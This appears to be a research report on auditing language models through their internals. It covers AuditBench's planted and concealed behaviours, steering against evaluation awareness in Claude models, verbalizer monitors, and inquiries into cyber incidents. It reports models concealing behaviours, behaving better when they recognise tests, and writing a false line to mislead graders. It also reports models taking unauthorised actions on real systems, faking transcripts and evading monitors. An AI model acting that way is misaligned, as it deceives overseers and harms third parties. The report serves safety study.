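Checks like these help a researcher decide whether a finding is sound, but they can't show what the search missed. Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's hidden behaviours, so researchers can't measure what share of them a search would find. When researchers plant a behaviour themselves, they know what there is to find and keep it from the searcher. They can then test the same searcher on the same models with different tools and count how often it finds the planted behaviour with each tool.

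### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing search strategies. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

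The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about tests that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4, a fictional model whose identity the trained model then took on.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at first, the document-trained models confessed to their planted behaviours on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%. So they added concealment training, also in two versions. In the lighter version, the model learned to imitate answers that did not reveal its behaviour. In the stronger version, it also learned to avoid writing confessions like those of another AI model playing PRISM-4, and its confession rate fell to 1% or 2%. The study used 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and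 concealed in two ways, for a total of 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

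### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Two other prompting tools, with a helper model | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| The same three prompting tools, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work by prompting the target model to write something other than a normal reply, such as the rest of an unfinished text. A helper model generates a large batch of varied prompts for them. The helper seems to matter most, since the same tools did no better than ordinary chat without it.

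The best tool's lead comes mainly from the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with lighter concealment training and 82.6% on those with stronger training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on the transcript-trained models must have been only about 31%. It isn't very surprising that models that learned a behaviour from documents reveal it when they have to continue a text.

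Five of the tools use the model's internals: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment training | Success with internal tools, compared with ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Transcripts | Lighter | Within 1 percentage point |
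| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Even the gain in the first row calls for some caution, because the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six from this group, the easiest to audit. A single behaviour can also move the averages a lot. One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. In this group, the investigator identified it in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. Because the group has only 14 behaviours, this one alone adds almost six points to the oracles' average, and it is one of the six that the researchers used for tuning. With two of the prompting tools, the investigator identified it in 15 runs.

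The extra tools did little to help on the hardest models, which had transcript training and the stronger concealment training. Nine of the 12 did worse than ordinary chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points.

### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the finding that a tool can turn up useful evidence without making audits more successful. They measured the evidence separately by running each tool without the investigator and having a judge that knew the hidden behaviour decide whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers give three reasons.

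The investigator may not use the tool enough. When it had text continuation without a helper, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of the runs. In document-trained models, the helper version reliably reveals behaviours that the investigator found only about 15% of the time without the helper. The helper version is better partly because it doesn't depend on the investigator to think of good prompts and keep trying.

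A noisy tool can also distract the investigator from methods that would have worked. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort pursuing these false leads. In the easiest group, this lowered the success rate by 11 points.

Petri's reports lowered scores by five points in the same group. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, which doesn't match the planted behaviours well. Investigators that read the reports questioned the target roughly a third as often as those without them. Half used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation, which investigators with ordinary chat almost never raised. This is a drawback of starting a search with a list of suspected behaviours. But the reports helped with one behaviour that tends to show over several turns, deferring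 to users who are wrong. Investigators with the reports identified it in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. They identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for ordinary chat.

Finally, the investigator may see the right evidence but misunderstand it. One model "solves" impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hardcoding. Petri's reports on another model directly described its escalating enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

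The judge had a much easier task because it already had the answer. Part of the gap therefore arises because recognising an answer is easier than thinking of one. For the same reason, researchers who learn what was planted before looking at a list of latents will tend to overrate the list.

### What the ten guesses measure

One correct guess out of ten counts as a success, so the score measures recall and does not penalise wrong guesses. If each successful run contains one correct guess, about 94% of the guesses made with the best tool miss the planted behaviour. A company auditing its own model would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right. AI-led searches that use no statistical test can report many false patterns, so investigating them could take a lot of work.

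False leads affect the score indirectly by using up the investigator's limited budget, which is probably why honesty steering did so badly. But a tool would not be penalised for adding several plausible, wrong guesses to the final list without displacing the right one.

An investigator with ten guesses could also include behaviours it would suspect in any chat model, such as flattery, and would sometimes be right. One way to estimate how much this helps would be to run the investigator on the original Llama model and count how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours.

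A guess that misses the planted behaviour may still be true. Llama has quirks of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove, and their training could add others. They scanned 11,060 transcripts from audits of the first versions of their models and found one unplanned behaviour they could reproduce. Some models finished an answer and then made up the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from models with the stronger concealment training.

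The cause was a bug that put a user's message in place of the model's answer in, on average, 11.2% of the examples for that training. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. An investigator that reported the invented messages would have made a true and useful discovery, but the benchmark would have counted it as a miss.

### Audits with verbalizers and neurons

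Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their investigator, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harder problem of finding the reason for a model's odd habits. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted tendency to exploit reward-model biases. It was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. It then learned to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. To succeed, the investigator had to establish that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list its odd habits.

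*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that an investigator without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time when it had natural language autoencoders. Without them, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Most audits still failed. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to show one of its habits, ran the verbalizer on the response, and found text that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The verbalizer mainly helped to explain the habits, and didn't significantly increase the number that the investigator found.

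The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned the content of the Oxford documents before it was trained to read activations. It might therefore have been repeating that content. But the references to reward models appeared most often at the token where the assistant's turn begins, and verbalizers trained on a later layer didn't produce them at all. Simple repetition would be unlikely to depend so much on the position and the layer.

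The scoring may also have favoured the new tool, because it is a verbalizer and so provides evidence from a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier set of grading instructions gave such evidence too little credit, so they added a clause about it. They then adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports. Adding the clause was reasonable, since evidence from internals can establish the motive.

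The results were different when the investigator could search the training data. With only the text from the first stage of training, which included the Oxford documents, it often found those documents almost immediately, and the verbalizer didn't help. With the data from every stage, it did worse because it assumed that the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. In that case, the verbalizer did raise the success rate. As with Petri's reports, a plausible expectation had misled the investigator. Neither benchmark compares exploratory and targeted search directly, but both suggest that an investigator should treat its first hypothesis as tentative.

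Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after finetuning, which helped an auditor find three kinds of planted behaviour from the models' weights. These were backdoors, which appear only after a hidden trigger, emergent misalignment, and traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output.

Shone and Dunlap also ran the comparison on public models whose makers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the removal methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. These models are a useful addition because they weren't made to test auditors.

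### Why the results differ

The 46.9% that AuditBench's internal tools score on the easiest models isn't directly comparable with the verbalizer's 12% to 15%, because naming a behaviour in one of ten guesses is much easier than establishing the motive behind dozens of habits. The 12% to 15% also comes from a single target model, so it doesn't show how much the rate would vary between models.

The tools also take different inputs. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracles always ran on the same 50 general prompts, so an investigator that noticed something odd in a conversation couldn't run them on it. The investigator in the verbalizer study could prompt the model to show a suspicious habit and then read the activations behind it, which is a large advantage if a behaviour appears only in certain circumstances. Shone and Dunlap's method, like other model diffing,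 highlights what training changed but needs the original model. These differences make it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the tool and how much from its setup.

How readily a model talks about its behaviour also affects how easily it can be audited, especially by prompting. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical settings. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an investigator found the bias by prompting alone (correlation 0.79). The pattern was similar in AuditBench, where the document-trained models were much more likely to confess before their concealment training and were easier to audit after it.

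The third difference is the strength of the investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the smallest model in its family, and stronger models have since replaced it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between tool and agent may narrow as agents improve. A better investigator would probably use its tools more persistently and be harder to distract, so some of the tools that failed in AuditBench are worth retesting. But strength isn't enough, since the more capable Sonnet 4.6 still won less than 3% of its audits when it had neither the verbalizer nor the training data.

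### Do planted behaviours leave unusually plain traces?

Developers don't normally train a model on thousands of examples of one fault, and doing so may make the fault unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that training on a single subject can affect a model's activations even on random text. If real faults leave fainter traces, tests on planted ones will overstate how well tools that examine model internals work.

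In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on models with about a billion parameters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters come up. For each quirk they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. Otherwise, a model might be easier to interpret only because its quirk was stronger.

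Six of the methods add the quirk to a finished model, as AuditBench does. The seventh adds it during a normal stage of training, in which the model learns which of two answers to prefer. Szablewski and colleagues changed some of the answer pairs so that the data favoured the quirk along with everything else the model was supposed to learn. A real model might well pick up a bias this way.

The researchers then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, mostly on text unrelated to the quirk. Models that behaved alike differed greatly in how easily these tools revealed the quirk. The more realistic method often produced less readable models. Readability dropped most with distillation, in which the researchers trained a fresh model on transcripts written by one that already had the quirk. Most of the 96 distilled models were far harder to read than the models they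 had learned from.

This confirms that planted behaviours can leave unusually plain traces, but they don't always. The distilled models also learned from transcripts of a single quirk after their normal training, so narrow training can't fully explain the plain traces. The differences between training methods weren't consistent across quirks, tools and types of model, except for distillation and, less reliably, the more realistic method. The models were also very small by current standards, and the investigators that interpreted the tools' output couldn't ask the model further questions, as an auditor could.

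The objection weakens the good results for internal tools in AuditBench, which came from document-trained models. It doesn't explain why prompting did better, since plain traces in the activations should have favoured the tools that read them. But those models also revealed their planted behaviours when they continued a text, and a real model usually won't have been trained on 40,000 documents about its own faults. Document training may therefore make both kinds of tool look more effective than they would be on real models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they help an AI agent, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

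*Pando* (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no decisions by following a hidden rule. Every agent saw the same ten questions with the model's answers, and some also saw an interpretability tool's output for those questions. The agents then had to predict the model's other decisions, so any advantage for the agents with tool output had to come from the tool. The paper argues that a method that struggles with a problem this simple and well controlled is unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

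The argument works if the planted behaviour is easier to find than a real one. That seems likely for a simple rule, but less likely for a distilled quirk or a model strongly trained to conceal its behaviour. Some natural faults, such as flattery, are easy to see in ordinary conversation if you look for them. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. A team choosing a tool for a real audit should therefore test it on transcript-trained and distilled models too, and give little weight to a high success rate on document-trained models alone.

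## Which findings have informed safety decisions

Unlike researchers testing for planted behaviours, a company about to release a model doesn't know in advance what there is to find, and it has to decide what to do about whatever its researchers discover. Companies have only recently begun to use evidence from internals in these decisions. Anthropic believes that its 2025 examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Other audits have followed, and a claim that interpretability "informed" a decision can now mean anything from a sentence in a long document to a change in the product. A five-level scale makes such claims easier to compare.

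1. **Cited in a safety assessment.** The developer publishes the finding as evidence, but would probably have reached the same conclusion without it.
2. **Changed an assessment's result.** A measurement or a conclusion came out differently because of the finding.
3. **Changed training.** The developer altered its training data or methods in response.
4. **Runs as a monitor.** A tool that reads activations checks a model while people are using it.
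5. **Delayed or blocked a release.** The developer held a model back because of what it found inside.

The order is rough, since a probe can run as a monitor without ever having changed an assessment.

### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Developers test for misbehaviour with honeypots, which are invented situations that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model learns that it will be replaced unless sales reach a target, and it can falsify the sales records. A model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

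Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety document published with the model, describes a run of 100 such prompts. The model took no misaligned action on any of them, but it said the situation looked like a test over 80% of the time. Setting those answers aside and judging the model on the rest would have worked only if the model always mentioned its suspicions.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* traces the steering work to someone wondering what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Anthropic describes a more gradual start. The audit had two parts, an open-ended comparison of the model's internals at different stages of training and a targeted study of evaluation awareness. The targeted study became the main focus after the researchers noticed that the model mentioned tests more often as training went on, and that the comparison suggested the same trend.

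For the comparison, they trained an SAE on the middle layer of one version of the model and measured which latents had become more active between an early version and the final one. On the honeypots, the latent whose activity increased most was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". They measured activity on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase. But the top ten also included latents for fragments of words and for colons in a data format, so somebody had to recognise which of the ten mattered.

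A second method used only the scores that two versions of the model give to each possible next token:

amplified = final + α (final − earlier)

With α = 0 this is the final model, and with α = 1 it exaggerates whatever changed. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more frequently, and often sooner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore suspects that the model could recognise tests from early on, and that training mainly made this recognition more prominent.

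The researchers then collected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE latents, four from the comparison and six found less systematically. Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts. One, for example, was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted each direction from the model's activations at every token and repeated the tests.

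| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Between 0% and 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The roughly 8% that people usually quote for this experiment is the highest result from 14 directions on one test. Most directions gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so they were probably easier to recognise than most tests. Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without steering, and on over 40% of the research sabotage prompts.

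The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers tried many directions and adjusted the steering strength to get visible effects. When they subtracted ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones, the model took no misaligned actions, in what would be 1,000 runs if each latent was tested on all 100 prompts. However, the random latents are a fair comparison only for the chosen latents, because the researchers gave all the latents the same length but didn't do this for the directions from pairs of prompts.

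Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that subtracting one pair of prompts worked in this case, and that the field's more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models contributed nothing. The system card supports a milder version of this claim. In a separate set of longer simulated conversations, it singles out two directions for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour: a pair of prompts and the SAE's "fake or suspicious content" latent. So a single pair did about as well as an SAE with a tiny fraction of the resources. But the SAE had helped make evaluation awareness the focus of the audit, which fits the DeepMind team's view that SAEs are mainly useful for discovery.

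### Whether steering revealed the misbehaviour or caused it

In one honeypot scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking its company's techniques and gets a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Without steering, it emphatically refused to delete the evidence and never mentioned a test. When steered away from "undergoing testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested had influenced the original answer, although a steered model is not quite the model that people will use.

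But the steered model deleted the files without any reasoning about whether it should. Models that misbehave on such prompts without steering usually do reason about this. Anthropic suggests that the model might have started carrying out every action the scenario made available, or that the steering might have damaged its reasoning.

The direction could also contain more than evaluation awareness. If it is an average of "this is a test" and "behave ethically", subtracting it would remove some of the model's ethics along with its suspicion that it is being tested, and the resulting misbehaviour would be weak evidence of how the model acts when it believes a situation is real. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the latents don't seem to be about ethics.

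Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent might also make the model more gullible than it would be in an ordinary conversation. The latent makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely, and a model in real use needs to be able to notice fraud. Most of the misbehaviour would be consistent with gullibility, since it consisted of obeying harmful instructions and going along with leading scenarios. The steered model seldom pursued harmful goals of its own.

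The researchers also looked for evidence without using steering, in 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model that misbehaved slightly more often. They excluded answers that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four of the latents weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. This suggests that the latents play some part in the model's normal behaviour. The earlier version was also more sensitive to steering, and it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic takes the difference between the two versions as a sign that later training brought some real improvement.

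Together, the experiments make it likely that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on some tests depended on recognising them, but they don't measure how often it would misbehave in real use. Researchers could learn more from models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently when they are being evaluated. If steering such a model brings back exactly the behaviour it was trained to show outside tests, steering has revealed how the model acts when it isn't being evaluated. If other bad behaviour also appears, the steering itself caused some of the effect.

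Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, and in its assessment still described the model as very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a journalist's account, agrees that the results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model, because the steered model was still at least as aligned as its predecessors. But the internal evidence changed how the company interpreted its test scores. Anthropic attributed the score of zero partly to evaluation awareness and called for more realistic tests. This puts the case at the second level of the scale.

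### Later audits

Anthropic next used verbalizers in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. This report has already discussed two of the findings, the model's habit of answering English prompts in other languages and its failure to mention that a calculating tool had returned the wrong sum. Of all the findings here, the language case comes closest to the third level, because it led the researchers to the faulty training examples, which a developer could then correct.

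The audit also produced a measure of unspoken evaluation awareness. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who is going to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure by varying factors that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test: whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, how realistic the prompt was, and whether they were steering the model's evaluation awareness. The measure moved as they predicted each time, even in transcripts where the model almost never voiced a suspicion.

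A transcript counted as aware if the text for any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. This rule makes false alarms more likely, but it flagged only two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In the result that attracted the most attention, which Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the verbalizer found unspoken awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real chats.

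The 26% figure is easy to misread because it counts how often awareness appears and doesn't measure the effect on behaviour. Some of the text only names the benchmark, and a model can recognise a familiar style of problem without solving it any differently. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 at least tried to measure the effect on behaviour.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, produced a more worrying example. The instructions for a training task prohibited macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". According to the verbalizer's text, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and meant the line to mislead them. Anyone could see that the line was false by comparing it with the rest of the code, so the internals add only the motive. In a follow-up, the researchers steered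 Opus 4.6 in a toy problem about odd and even numbers. The result makes it more credible that verbalizers can pick up unspoken reasoning about rewards, but it does not test what Mythos Preview intended.

Evidence from model internals has since become a regular part of Anthropic's assessments. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If so, explaining the rules more clearly is unlikely to be enough to prevent them.

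Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is available to everyone. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from simulated conversations, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

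These figures come from a critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema objects that the system card includes little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or might just refuse to cooperate, and readers need to know which, and by how much, to adjust the test results. The Sonnet 4.5 card included a rough estimate of this a year earlier.

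### Inquiries after something has gone wrong

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. According to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), one of them uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code.

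Anthropic found all four incidents by reading text. It found three in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found no other cases as severe. Running a verbalizer at that scale would be impractical.

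Model internals become useful once investigators know which transcripts matter. An agent that attacks a real company while believing it is part of an exercise has a different fault from one that attacks after noticing the company is real. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable effort into them.

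A separate incident shows how much could depend on the answer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

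XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better on the test because training had improved them or because they were more aware of being evaluated. The same question arose about Sonnet 4.5. Steering might help settle the dispute, but the two sides would first have to agree on whether steering reveals misbehaviour or causes it.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The rating therefore changed because of how the models had behaved, and any evidence from internals played at most a supporting part.

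### Monitors in production

Probes are used in practice more than any other tool that reads activations. They need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model already computes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, so they designed new kinds of probe. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic have shown that probes work well for detecting misuse of frontier models.

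These probes look for misuse, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack. Misuse is far easier to detect than deception because developers can write as many examples of harmful requests as they like and mostly agree on which ones count. The success of misuse probes is therefore weak evidence that a deception probe would work as well in production, especially since the best published deception probes still miss many lies about planted goals. Even for misuse, a developer can use a probe as a first check that takes little compute and pass whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier.

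Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team's stated aim is to catch misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. This is more ambitious than flagging harmful requests, and the tools are known to invent details.

Developers who use a verbalizer as a monitor may also be tempted to train on its output, especially when it reports a problem. If they trained a model to produce activations that the verbalizer describes in harmless terms, the model might learn to do so without becoming any safer. Dubach worries that this would make verbalizers less useful for audits. Developers can avoid this risk by keeping the monitor's output out of training.

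### OpenAI and outside investigators

OpenAI discovered the toxic persona latent, which would be a natural candidate for a monitor because its activity rose before misaligned answers appeared. But there seems to be no public account of OpenAI using it, or any other finding about model internals, in a decision about a released model.

In OpenAI's largest known incident, in July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found that neither METR's 91-page report on the incident nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators mostly relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers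 couldn't either.

Internal evidence would have been valuable here because the agents had extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found small successful fakes in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better ones that it had missed. A word search is a crude test, and researchers may have done work that the reports leave out. Still, the published conclusions rest on the agents' own writing, which some of the agents had tampered with.

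OpenAI's preferred safeguard also reads text. The company believes its usual monitor of a model's written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. That may be true, and it is a good argument for leaving such monitors on. OpenAI has also shown some interest in internals. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata now works.

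### Where the cases fall

No published release decision is known to have depended on evidence from model internals. In the most prominent recent delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company said it did so because safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development. That reason concerns the company's safeguards in general and doesn't refer to anything researchers found inside a particular model.

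| Case | Level of influence | How the finding arose | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering against evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 | Changed an assessment's result | Open-ended comparison, then targeted search | Random directions, other tests and an earlier version of the model |
| Language switching, Opus 4.6 | Cited, and traced to faulty training data | Open-ended reading | Found the training examples they had predicted |
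| Wrong sum from a tool, Opus 4.6 | Cited | Open-ended reading, after a behavioural test | A second interpretability method |
| Unspoken evaluation awareness, Opus 4.6 | Cited | Targeted search | Three changes that should raise or lower it |
| False line about macros, Mythos Preview | Cited | Open-ended reading | A related experiment on a different model |
| Awareness of transgression, Mythos 5 | Cited | Follow-up to known behaviour | No test given in the card's summary |
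| Evaluation awareness scores, Mythos 5.2 | Cited | Targeted search | A judge scored each transcript, with little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour |
| Misuse probes, Gemini | Runs as a monitor | Targeted search | Conditions unlike the training data, such as longer texts |
| Monitors that translate activations, Anthropic | Runs as a monitor | Developed from a general-purpose tool | Tests of the underlying verbalizers, with mixed results |
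| None known | Delayed or blocked a release | | |

The incident inquiries are missing from the table because each drew on many kinds of evidence, with no single internal finding to place.

Eight of the nine cases come from Anthropic, and in all nine the developer is reporting on its own models. This limits what readers can conclude from the table. A company can choose which findings to publish, and it has little reason to describe audits in which interpretability took time and produced nothing useful. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments because they don't have the activations, and they can't easily tell whether a finding influenced a decision or only appeared in the document that justified it.

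The accounts still deserve some credit, because the Sonnet 4.5 results made a new product look worse than its test scores did, and Anthropic published the experiment's weaknesses along with them. Other developers may say less about what they do. A table compiled from public documents partly reflects how much each company publishes, so it doesn't show that only Anthropic uses internal evidence.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

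On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety within six to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models don't express and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

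Part of the reason is that Claude and other systems had by then attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody had to explain why. Another part is that reading a model's output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems, because models do more of their work without writing it down. Researchers have also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but easier to translate its activations into text.

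In the announcement, the team says the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the audits, where verbalizers produced good leads but the researchers usually wanted a second method before they believed them. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* makes a related argument about the field as a whole. It says that neither behavioural methods nor interpretability can meet the standard implied by the common claim that we must look inside a model because a deceptive one could fake its behaviour.

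A monitor can be useful without being reliable on its own if it fails in different cases from the other safeguards. But the other safeguards are getting weaker. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they were also more likely than earlier models to evade a monitor that had access only to their actions. The report concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.
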